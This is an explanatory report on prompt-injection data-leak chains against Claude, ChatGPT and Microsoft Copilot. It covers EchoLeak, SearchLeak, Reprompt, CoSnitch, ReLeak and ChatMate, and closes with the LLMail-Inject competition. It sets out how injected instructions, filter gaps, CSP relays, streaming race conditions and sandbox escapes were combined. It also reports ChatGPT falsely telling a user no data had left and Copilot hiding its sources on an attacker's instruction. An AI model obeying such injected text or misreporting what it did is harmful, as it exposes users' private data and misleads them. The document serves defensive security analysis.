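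The technical report, Luz's *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (2026), explains that the web-fetch tool could not be used to send data out. Claude declined to fetch suspicious URLs, and the tool was unavailable in the first exchange of a conversation, when the hidden instructions arrived. Claude's code sandbox could connect only to a short list of servers, but the list included Anthropic's own programming interface, or API. The researchers had Claude upload a file through that API to an account they controlled.

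The allowlist worked as Anthropic had configured it, since the sandbox connected only to an approved server. But an allowlist of servers does not distinguish between the accounts on a server, and an attacker can open an Anthropic account too. The same problem can arise wherever a sandbox is allowed to reach a public storage or code-hosting service.

The attacker also has to be able to read what arrives. Luz first considered sending the stolen text to the attacker's account as an ordinary prompt. That would not have worked because Anthropic does not let account holders read back the prompts sent under their accounts, a restriction meant to protect customers' privacy.

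Luz published the findings on 18 March 2026. By then Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw, which broke the chain as Oasis had built it. The page, updated on 27 May, still describes the other two flaws as "currently being addressed". Fixing only the flaw that lets instructions in leaves the upload available to the next injection. Oasis later described the same upload in a report on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, where the instructions arrived by a different route.

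Luz recommends asking for the user's approval before an assistant uses any tool on the first prompt. In Claudy Day, the user expected a simple answer to a simple question, so such a request would have had a fair chance of arousing suspicion.

### Background services behind a code sandbox

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that OpenAI had cut off from direct internet access. Containers still need some outside services to function, and in 2026 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, described two leaks through such services.

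Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data can leak through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. OpenAI's container could not connect to an outside server, but it could still look up a domain name. A lookup passes from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for that domain, which an attacker can run. If the name contains encoded data, the attacker receives that data without an ordinary web request.

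The researchers demonstrated this with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files. Theirs acted as a personal doctor. When the user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. Pasting a copied prompt into an ordinary conversation could start the same leak. The attacker did not need the whole document because the model had picked out the most valuable part.

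ChatGPT normally displays the destination and the data and asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but no such request appeared here. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not flag the lookups as a transfer. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had not, so an assistant's account of where data went is poor evidence.

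Answers to the lookups could also carry commands into the container, giving the researchers remote control of it outside the safety checks that apply to the model's normal output. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

The later finding, reported in Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, did not involve the outside internet. Check Point Research lists the report in *AI Research* with the date 8 September 2026. Containers sometimes have to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they all used this store.

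Artifactory lets users attach short pieces of text, called properties, to the items it stores. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that the credentials inside each container allowed both reading properties and changing some of them. The researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, they could also send larger amounts of data by splitting it across several properties and reassembling it on the other side.

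To read a victim's mail, an attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session, for example through a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a custom GPT, according to IlSoftware.it. That instruction told ChatGPT to check the package store, where the attacker had left the actual task. The instruction itself could therefore be short and fairly bland, and the attacker could change the task later.

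In the demonstration, ChatGPT read the task, retrieved messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and left them in the store for the attacker's session to collect. It also answered the victim's question as usual. According to ETN's Finnish report, *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail". A user who had asked about something unrelated to email might have noticed this, but too late to stop the transfer.

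OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the shared package store. Read-only credentials for the store would also have closed this channel, because the attacker could not have left a task there and the victim's session could not have left an answer.

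## How did separate flaws combine in EchoLeak and SearchLeak?

EchoLeak and SearchLeak are leak chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in June 2025 and June 2026. Each chain ended with an image whose URL contained private data, and a Microsoft service passed that data on to the attacker. The researchers published every step and named the safeguards they encountered, so readers can work out which weaknesses mattered. Microsoft fixed both on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

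### The evidence on EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The team's head, Ravia (2025), gives the fullest account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, who said the team spent about three months working out how Copilot works internally. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May, and Aim held back its findings until the fix was complete.

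Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the chain in an academic case study with four steps and a timeline. They worked only from public reports and did not reproduce the attack, so they do not independently confirm Aim's account. They also leave open an important detail, the source of the request to the attacker's server. They write that it would come from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's own network address, but the CSP would have blocked a direct request from the victim's browser. Microsoft's response is better evidence for Aim's account, because the company thanked Aim for the report, issued a CVE and told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers.

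### An email that read like office business

The attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. The email had no effect until the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved the email as relevant. An email about one subject would come up only for related questions, so Aim wrote a long one covering many routine workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and Aim did not know how Copilot's search ranked messages.

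The attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question, so someone who never used Copilot was safe. This qualifies Aim's claim that the attack needed no specific behaviour from the victim. The chain still counts as zero-click because the victim didn't have to open the email or mention it.

Before reaching the model, the email had to pass a classifier that Microsoft trained to recognise injected instructions. Aim's email passed because its instructions read as requests to the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant. Office email is full of requests, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one might also block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train on.

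Copilot normally shows which messages it used for an answer, which could have exposed the hostile email. But the email contained an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot complied. The leak would have worked without this step, but the victim would have had a better chance of tracing it.

Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign was that an email from outside the company directed the model to information from inside it. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and wants safeguards that look for it. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sees no need for a new term for an old weakness of language models. Both can be right, because if the model cannot tell where an instruction came from, the software around it has to track the source and restrict what outside text can influence.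 Aim offers a product that it says does this, but Ravia publishes no test results for it.

Aim's two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. According to the company's question-and-answer page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have kept this email away from the model. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced such options with its patches. If so, both accounts could be correct, Ravia's for the period before the patches and the page's for the period after.

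### The URL filter and the less common notation

Once its instructions reached the model, the attack still needed a way to send data out. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot requires the user's approval for actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. That left Copilot's answer, and Aim's first idea was to have it include a link to Aim's server, with the most sensitive material from the conversation in the URL.

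Copilot also had a safeguard against this, which removed external hyperlinks from answers before the user could click them. The filter recognised the common Markdown form, where the label and the URL are side by side, but missed a less common form that puts the URL elsewhere in the text. The chat interface rendered both as clickable hyperlinks.

Aim now had a working one-click leak. The filter and the renderer, the part of the interface that displays the answer, parsed the same text by different rules, so an attacker could use any form that only the renderer recognised. Adding the missing form to the filter closes this particular gap, but filtering the converted HTML covers both forms at once.

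Microsoft (2025) distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The injection classifier is probabilistic. The URL filter was a fixed rule, but its guarantee covered only the notation its developers had included. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's safeguards failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface so large. That unpredictability explains the classifier's failure well enough, but not the filter's, which was an ordinary parsing error that could have occurred in software without AI.

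### The image and the relay

Aim then replaced the hyperlink with an image to remove the need for a click. The image used the same less common notation and passed the same filter. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities where Reddy and Gujral count four steps, because the image step added no new flaw in Copilot and relied only on the browser loading images as it normally does.

The browser then refused to load the picture because the CSP on Copilot's page did not list Aim's server. The zero-click attack would have ended here if it had depended on loading the picture from a server outside that list.

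Aim therefore looked for a permitted domain that would pass the request on. The list Ravia reproduces contains 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of the domain they name. One of those 11 was for SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites and shared files. Each SharePoint customer gets a subdomain, so an attacker can get one by becoming a customer. Aim found a SharePoint function that fetches outside content for a page, so a SharePoint server would contact Aim's server and deliver the stolen text. This worked only if the victim had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which made it a poor fit for a zero-click attack.

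A service behind Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting program, also relayed the stolen text, but without needing an invitation. The victim's browser requested an image from Teams, which the CSP allowed. That request contained a URL on Aim's server that included the stolen text, and the Teams service then requested that URL.

Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, like the one on claude.com in Claudy Day, but Ravia's description fits a relay better. With a redirect, the browser goes to the new address and checks it against the CSP too, whereas with a relay, it never contacts the attacker's server and so doesn't check that server's address. This relaying is SSRF, and it has to be fixed on the server that does the fetching or in the list that permits it.

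The chain could leak anything in the model's context for that answer, including the chat history and any files and emails Copilot had retrieved. The attacker did not have free access to the victim's mailbox, but the right question from the victim could bring much of it into the context.

### SearchLeak: a search query that acted as an instruction

*SearchLeak* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes the later chain, CVE-2026-42824. Varonis researchers attacked the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which searches a user's emails, meetings and files. Like many search pages, it accepts a query in its URL, so anyone can create a link that opens the page with a search already entered.

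Copilot treated the query as a prompt and followed any instructions in it. The attacker sent the victim a link with instructions in its query for Copilot to search the mailbox, pick out a piece of information and put it in the URL of an image. Copilot ran the query as soon as the victim opened the link. Claudy Day used a similar feature of Claude.ai, but the victim also had to press Enter.

Security software that checks domain reputation would have let the link through because it led to a genuine Microsoft page. A filter for hostile emails or documents would not have helped much, because the text arrived as the user's own query. Varonis had already used this technique against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it still worked in the enterprise version, which is supposed to have extra safeguards.

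A search page can avoid the problem by passing the query to an ordinary search engine as search terms. If its makers want the model to interpret the query, the page can fill in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, though Claudy Day showed that this is a weaker defense.

### An image that loaded before the sanitiser ran

Microsoft expected that an answer might contain harmful HTML. Its sanitiser, the code that makes output safe to display, wrapped the answer in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text without sending any requests it contained.

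The sanitiser ran after Copilot had finished its answer, but chat interfaces stream responses, displaying them while the model is still generating them, as Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) explains. During streaming, Copilot's page briefly rendered the model's HTML instead of showing it as text. If an answer took eight seconds and the image element was complete after two, the browser would request the image at once, and the sanitiser would run six seconds later. The user might then see a harmless block of text where the image had been.

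This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Attackers often need many attempts to win a race because they can't control the timing. Here they could ask for the image early in a longer answer, so the race was probably easy to win, though Varonis gives no success rate.

An image element might arrive in two pieces, neither of which looks like an image on its own, so checking each new piece of text separately would not be enough. Chrome for Developers therefore advises developers to sanitise the full combined output before rendering it. In a streaming interface, the software checks everything received so far whenever new text arrives, and only then updates the page. Microsoft's sanitiser checked the whole answer, but only once, after the browser had already acted on part of it.

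### Bing as the relay

The CSP still blocked the image from loading directly from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying its URL, and Bing's server then fetches the picture to analyse it.

The attack used that feature to relay the stolen text. The victim's browser sent Bing an approved request containing a second URL, which pointed to the attacker's server and included the text. Bing fetched the second URL, and the attacker read the text in the server's log. Copilot's CSP did not apply to Bing's request because a CSP controls what a particular page can fetch, according to W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026).

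In Varonis's example, the stolen text was an email title containing a security code. Services often put one-time codes in the subject line, so an attacker might need nothing else to get past a login check. Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. This follows because the search page can find anything the user is allowed to open, but the published example shows only the theft of an email title.

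The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) calls the flaw fully mitigated and classes it as command injection. That class fits the search query better than the sanitiser or the Bing relay, but the advisory doesn't specify which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a lower CVSS score than EchoLeak (6.5 against 9.3), partly because SearchLeak needed a click.

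### What remains when one link is removed

The table removes one link at a time and leaves the others in place. "Removed" means that the weakness is gone entirely, not just harder to exploit.

| Chain | Link removed | What remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The email passes the injection classifier | No leak from this email | Inference from the mechanism |
| EchoLeak | The URL filter misses the less common notation | No leak; the filter removes the hyperlink or image | Aim saw the filter remove the common notation |
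| EchoLeak | The browser loads an image without a click | A one-click leak through a hyperlink | Aim built this version |
| EchoLeak | The Teams service relays the request | A blocked image request, but the one-click hyperlink still works, as does the SharePoint relay if the victim accepts an invitation | Aim found both alternatives |
| SearchLeak | Copilot follows instructions in the search query | An odd search, and no leak | Varonis's reasoning |
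| SearchLeak | The image loads before the sanitiser runs | An image element displayed as text, and no leak | Varonis's reasoning |
| SearchLeak | Bing fetches the attacker's URL | A blocked image request if the CSP no longer lists Bing, or a request that stops at Bing's server | Varonis's reasoning |

The EchoLeak rows show that any leak required two of the four links, the injected email and the gap in the URL filter. The image and the Teams relay were necessary only for the zero-click version. If a team fixed the relay and retested the original attack, the browser would block the image, and the team might conclude that it had stopped the leak even though the hyperlink version still worked.

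The classifier row needs the most caution, because a real classifier is unlikely to remove its link entirely. If it caught nine out of ten hostile emails, and each new wording had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 22 differently worded emails would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts do not help against a URL filter that covers every notation, because the same rule applies each time.

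### Was each link in SearchLeak necessary?

Varonis says SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses. Without the search query, the attacker could not get an image into the answer. Without the race condition, the sanitiser would have made the image harmless, and without Bing, the CSP would have blocked the request. This argument is sound for the chain as Varonis built it, since the page had no fallback like EchoLeak's hyperlink.

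The claim that SearchLeak needed every one of its weaknesses is inferred from how the parts worked. Varonis doesn't report fixing one weakness at a time and rerunning the attack, and outside researchers couldn't do that on Microsoft's servers. The Next Web writes that each weakness was insufficient on its own, which is a different and weaker claim. None of the links in EchoLeak's attack chain was sufficient on its own either, yet the data could still leak without two of them.

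The claim is also weaker if an attacker can substitute one weakness for another of the same kind. SearchLeak needed some way to get instructions into Copilot, but it may not have needed the search query. EchoLeak had used an email, and Copilot's enterprise search reads emails too, so a hostile message among the results might have worked. Varonis does not report trying this, and by 2026 Microsoft's classifiers might have caught such a message.

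Bing may also have been replaceable. The CSP that Ravia reproduced in 2025 already listed Bing, SharePoint and Teams, so a page under it had at least three possible relays. Microsoft may have changed the list or the services by 2026, but removing Bing would have been certain to stop the leak only if no other listed service fetched URLs on request.

The race condition is the hardest of the three flaws for an attacker to replace. If the sanitiser had run before the page displayed anything, the browser would have shown the model's images and hyperlinks as text, whatever notation they used. An attacker would then have needed a flaw in the sanitiser itself or a tool that could send data out without displaying it.

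Defenders therefore benefit most from a repair that stops a whole class of substitutes. Blocking one query or removing one relay breaks the published chain, but sanitising every answer before display also breaks versions that nobody has built yet, as long as they depend on the browser. Microsoft says it looks for variants beyond the reported case, but its SearchLeak advisory is too brief to show whether it did so.

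### Controls that act at the wrong time or place

Most of the safeguards in these two chains did what their developers had designed them to do. They failed because another component acted earlier, elsewhere or by different rules:

| Safeguard | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| URL filter (EchoLeak) | Hyperlinks and images in the common notation | The renderer, which also accepted the less common notation |
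| Sanitiser (SearchLeak) | The finished answer | The browser, which displayed the answer during streaming |
| CSP (both chains) | Requests from the victim's browser | Requests from the servers behind Teams and Bing |

A control applied to the final output does not restrict a component that acts before the output is final, and a control in the browser does not restrict a server. The same mismatch was behind ShadowLeak and the leak through OpenAI's log viewer.

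Reviewers can easily miss the mismatch because each team can test its own part and find that it works. The sanitiser's developers can give it a finished answer containing an image and see harmless text come out. The team responsible for the CSP can try an unlisted domain and see the browser block it. The flaw appears only in a test that follows one piece of data from the model to the network and records, in order, every component that handles it.

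A test for leaks in a streaming interface has to record network requests while the answer is still arriving, because in SearchLeak the finished page looked safe. A tester can place an image early in a long answer, point it at a server the tester controls, and check whether a request arrives before the answer ends. The tester should also run the test with the CSP switched off, because a working CSP can block the request and hide a broken sanitiser until someone finds a relay.

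Varonis advises companies to treat any domain listed in the CSP as a possible way for data to leave if it fetches URLs supplied by users, as link previews, image search, web page translation and document conversion do. Microsoft owned Teams, SharePoint and Bing, and an attacker could still use all three to reach an outside server. Before approving a domain, a reviewer therefore has to know what its servers do with a URL written by a stranger, as well as who owns it. A feature added later can make an approved domain unsafe without any change to the CSP.

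Relays of this kind leave some evidence on the victim's side. Unlike ShadowLeak's request, the first request in both Copilot chains came from the user's browser and contained the stolen text. An employer that inspects encrypted web traffic could have recorded it, although it went to a Microsoft service that employees use every day. The Next Web suggests watching for unusual requests to Bing's image search. That would have worked for SearchLeak but not for EchoLeak, which used Teams. A more general search would look for requests to approved services that contain a second, unapproved URL, but it would raise false alarms because ordinary previews and image searches also produce such requests.

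## Why did new leak paths appear in Copilot after earlier ones were closed?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, three security teams published six named leak chains in Microsoft's Copilot products, including EchoLeak and SearchLeak. New chains were possible mainly because Microsoft's repairs closed particular leak paths while an outsider's text could still steer the model. Copilot also gained new features, such as creating files and running code, and some of them provided new ways to leak data.

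Microsoft uses the Copilot name for both a consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, and a workplace one, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It maintains them separately, so a fix to one does not necessarily protect users of the other.

### Copilot Personal: Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis, which later found SearchLeak, reported an attack chain called Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025. Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. When the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft URL that contained a prompt, Copilot ran the prompt. Copilot had a safeguard against sending data out, but The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that it covered only the initial request, so the same action succeeded when Copilot repeated it.

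The attacker's server then controlled the conversation by giving Copilot a new instruction each time it returned with a result. The server could base each question on the last answer. If an answer revealed the victim's industry, the server could ask for more sensitive details about their work. None of these questions appeared in the original URL, so an investigator with only the URL could not tell what the attacker had taken. According to Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat.

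Reprompt, as Varonis built it, did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. But five months later, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which put a prompt into Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page in much the same way.

Varonis found another chain, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), largely by talking to Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Copilot explained each refusal, and the researchers used each explanation to plan their next question. Copilot eventually revealed how to build a URL that would run a prompt as soon as someone opened it. The URL led to the same website as Reprompt's, so CoSnitch affects the consumer product.

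At first the researchers could take only what the victim had told Copilot, but the attack could also reach Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. CoSnitch could also persist through Copilot's permanent memory, where a hostile web page could plant instructions when Copilot summarised it. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove those instructions. After an attack like this, users need to check and clear the assistant's memory as well as secure the account.

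Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft fixed Reprompt, so CoSnitch's discovery does not show that the Reprompt fix failed. Microsoft did not fix CoSnitch until August 2026, so a URL could presumably still start a prompt in Copilot for about seven months after the January fix.

### ReLeak: one email, three exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the successor to Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

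Like EchoLeak, each chain began with an email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary question. Copilot refused direct instructions, but Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that it could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that it followed an instruction presented as a business requirement. Aim's 2025 email had disguised its instructions the same way.

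The chains differed in how the data left:

- **Image (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential information in the URL of a Markdown image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, Bing's servers requested an address on the attacker's server and passed the information on.
- **Saved file (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a document containing a URL with the stolen data in it, and the document went into OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services. A background service at Microsoft then visited the URL.
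- **Code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server, although the sandbox was supposed to have no network access.

Saved files are the least familiar of these leak paths. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers reproduced the leak with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in their tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

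Copilot normally asks for approval before it sends content out, but saving a document in the employee's own storage does not look like sending, and the employee saw no request for approval. Data could leave through the document only because another service later read it and followed the URL. A designer who lists the ways data can leave a product therefore has to trace what happens to each file after the assistant has finished with it.

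A tester who records network traffic only while Copilot is answering would catch SearchLeak's early image request but miss one made eight minutes later. This chain's request came from Microsoft's servers, so, as with ShadowLeak, it would not pass through an employer's web gateway. Unlike ShadowLeak, this chain left a document behind, so an investigator could search stored files for unfamiliar URLs containing long strings of data.

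### Two escapes from the same sandbox

Microsoft stated in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave Copilot's code sandbox, but Cato's researchers sent data out of it. Antipov notes that agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those products.

Another team had escaped Copilot's sandbox that summer. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an attack by Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company, in which a malicious document gave the attacker a live channel into the victim's Copilot session. The attacker could read the victim's Microsoft 365 data by sending a prompt, reading Copilot's full answer and deciding what to ask next. Microsoft tracks the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, with a CVSS score of 8.8.

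Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and compares it with Reprompt, where the attacker's server also chose its questions as it went. Reprompt used internet access that Copilot was meant to have. ChatMate had to break out of the sandbox to create a connection, and a person operated it. Both are worse than a chain that sends out one piece of data, because the attacker does not have to guess in advance what the victim's mailbox contains.

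Two teams broke the same isolation at about the same time. Rubrik published its findings on 6 August 2026, and Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The separate CVE numbers suggest that the teams used different flaws. Check Point had found a way out of ChatGPT's supposedly isolated container earlier that year. A vendor's statement that a sandbox has no network access describes the intended design, and customers who depend on that isolation should ask how the vendor tests it.

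### Did ReLeak reuse SearchLeak's Bing route?

Bing relayed the stolen data in both SearchLeak and ReLeak's image chain. Antipov calls the two channels analogous but notes that SearchLeak needed a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, and Cato reported another Bing relay only about seven to twelve weeks later.

It is less clear whether SearchLeak and ReLeak used the same function in Bing. SearchLeak used Bing's image search, but Infosecurity Magazine, Antipov and Punto Informatico say only that Bing fetched the address in ReLeak. Fadilpašić says ReLeak went through Teams, as EchoLeak did, but the other three accounts agree on Bing.

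Microsoft might have fixed SearchLeak in the search page or the sanitiser, for instance, and left Bing able to fetch outside addresses for Copilot. ReLeak would then have needed only a new way to get an image into an answer. Or Microsoft might have restricted the picture-search function, and Cato might then have found another Bing function that did the same job. The fix might also have been incomplete.

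If Microsoft left a known relay in place, it failed to repair something that Varonis had published. If it missed a second function in Bing, it failed to look for variants, which is a more common and more forgivable mistake. It is unclear from the public record which happened, because Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory does not identify the repaired component. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the CVE entry for ReLeak's image chain was still "reserved", meaning it had a number but no published details.

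The separate CVE number for ReLeak's image chain does not settle the question either. The two chains differed in how the instructions arrived and whether the victim had to click, and either difference might have justified a new number.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* examined the lists of domains approved by the CSP on several Copilot pages. The lists differed from page to page and included test environments, and some entries appeared to contain individual employees' usernames. The researcher concluded that Microsoft does not control the lists tightly and that they are unlikely to stop data leaks reliably. If so, removing one Bing function from one list would protect against little more than the published attack.

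### What the repairs left in place

The table lists the chains roughly in the order Microsoft repaired them. For most, it is unclear which link it repaired, so the last column lists links that remained usable, judging by later attacks or by ReLeak's other chains.

| Chain | Product | Reported | Repaired | Link repaired | Link left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Unclear | Instructions in an email, used again in ReLeak |
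| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | Unclear | A prompt in a URL, used in CoSnitch |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unclear | Early June 2026 | Unclear | A relay through Bing, possibly a different one, used in ReLeak |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 2026 | Unclear | No later chain known |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unclear; published 6 August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Another way out of the sandbox, used in ReLeak |
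| ReLeak, code sandbox | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Sandbox exit | Image and saved-file exits |
| ReLeak, saved file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Saved-file exit | Image exit |
| ReLeak, image | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Image exit | Instructions in an email, as far as is known |

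The date of EchoLeak's repair comes from Willison (2025), who noted that Microsoft had finished rolling it out. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft made the ReLeak repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

ReLeak gives the best evidence of what Microsoft was repairing. All three chains started with the same kind of email, so a repair that stopped Copilot from following instructions in such emails would have ended all three at once. But Microsoft issued three repairs over about two months. The simplest explanation is that it closed the leak paths one at a time. After it repaired the sandbox in September, an attacker could still have used either of the other paths for almost eight weeks, and the image path for four days after that.

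While all three exits were open, an attacker who lost one could have used another, so no single exit was necessary for a leak. The researchers did not demonstrate the three chains running together, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but an attacker would not have needed to combine them to switch between exits. The injected instruction was the only link that all three chains shared.

Keeping outside email away from the model would have broken that link. If the setting for ignoring external emails works as Aim Labs described, it should have stopped all three ReLeak chains when the email came from outside. The drawback is considerable, because with the setting on, Copilot could not answer questions about messages from suppliers or customers.

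### Did Copilot become safer?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They argued that as Copilot gains more ways to act, the old weakness gains more ways to leak data. On this view, Microsoft keeps closing individual leak paths without fixing that weakness, so each new feature may create another. An Ars Technica article, reposted by SoylentNews as *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, makes a similar argument about the whole industry, which it says relies on ad hoc guardrails to limit the consequences.

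Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that verdict. The same record can be read more favourably to Microsoft, since outside researchers found the flaws, told the company privately and published after the repairs. Microsoft's layered defences also had some effect, as Copilot refused Cato's direct instructions and SearchLeak needed three weaknesses to get through. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, although a leak through Microsoft's own servers would be hard for a customer to notice.

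ReLeak required no more from the victim than EchoLeak, since both were zero-click. It also had three exits, while EchoLeak's published zero-click version relied on one kind. If the layers had become much stronger, one would expect later attacks to require more from the victim or the attacker.

The attacker's effort is harder to compare. Aim spent about three months studying Copilot for EchoLeak. For ReLeak, according to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Neither he nor Infosecurity Magazine says how many attempts this took or how long. A stronger defence might have forced the researchers to try many more wordings, but automation would have made those attempts easy. Refusals helped both Cato and Varonis, so a vendor could explain them more briefly and watch for accounts that receive many. Shorter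 explanations would be less useful to honest users, though.

Microsoft appears to have responded faster in 2026. Repairs took about five months for EchoLeak and Reprompt and about eight for CoSnitch. ReLeak's sandbox flaw took four to seven weeks, and its other two flaws took twelve to sixteen. These figures are ranges because Antipov gives a range of report dates for the three flaws together. The sample is small and the flaws differ, but the comparison is some evidence of better repair work. It is little help in predicting whether the next feature will leak.

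The critical reading therefore better explains why new paths kept appearing. The two readings are compatible, and the favourable one is correct that outside testing closed several paths. ChatGPT had a similar problem. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped the assistant from altering URLs, but ZombieAgent leaked data through URLs that needed no alteration.

None of this shows that Copilot is less safe than its rivals. Varonis found three of the six named chains, and the team now at Cato found two, so most of the record comes from two groups that already knew the product well. Copilot is also an attractive target for researchers because so many companies use it. Microsoft's disclosure policy adds to the count too. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) describes three further CVEs that Microsoft published on 7 May 2026 as part of an initiative to disclose flaws in its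 cloud services, even when customers don't need to take any action. A vendor that fixed the same flaws without disclosing them would have a shorter list but might be no safer.

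## How often do these attacks succeed in tests, and have attackers used them?

Researchers built all the Copilot chains described above and revised each one until it worked. These demonstrations show that a leak is possible but not how often attacks succeed, because researchers seldom report how many attempts failed. In public competitions, hundreds of people attack a simulated assistant for prize money, and the organisers record every attempt, including the failures.

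### An email assistant under attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition most similar to EchoLeak. Most of its organisers worked at Microsoft, and 839 people took part. Participants wrote emails to a simulated employee, whose assistant ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or Microsoft's Phi-3 and had a tool for sending email. An attack succeeded only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, no defence detected it, and the assistant then called the tool with the right address and content.

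In three of the competition's four levels, the assistant only had to send the word "confirmation" to a given address. Only Level 4 tested exfiltration, because the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it.

The organisers protected the assistant with one of four defences, or with all four at once. Spotlighting marks emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Prompt Shield, Microsoft's own classifier, looks for injected instructions in the text. An LLM judge reads the emails and flags injections. TaskTracker checks whether the model's internal activity shifts after it reads outside text. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which step had failed, but could not see the assistant's answers.

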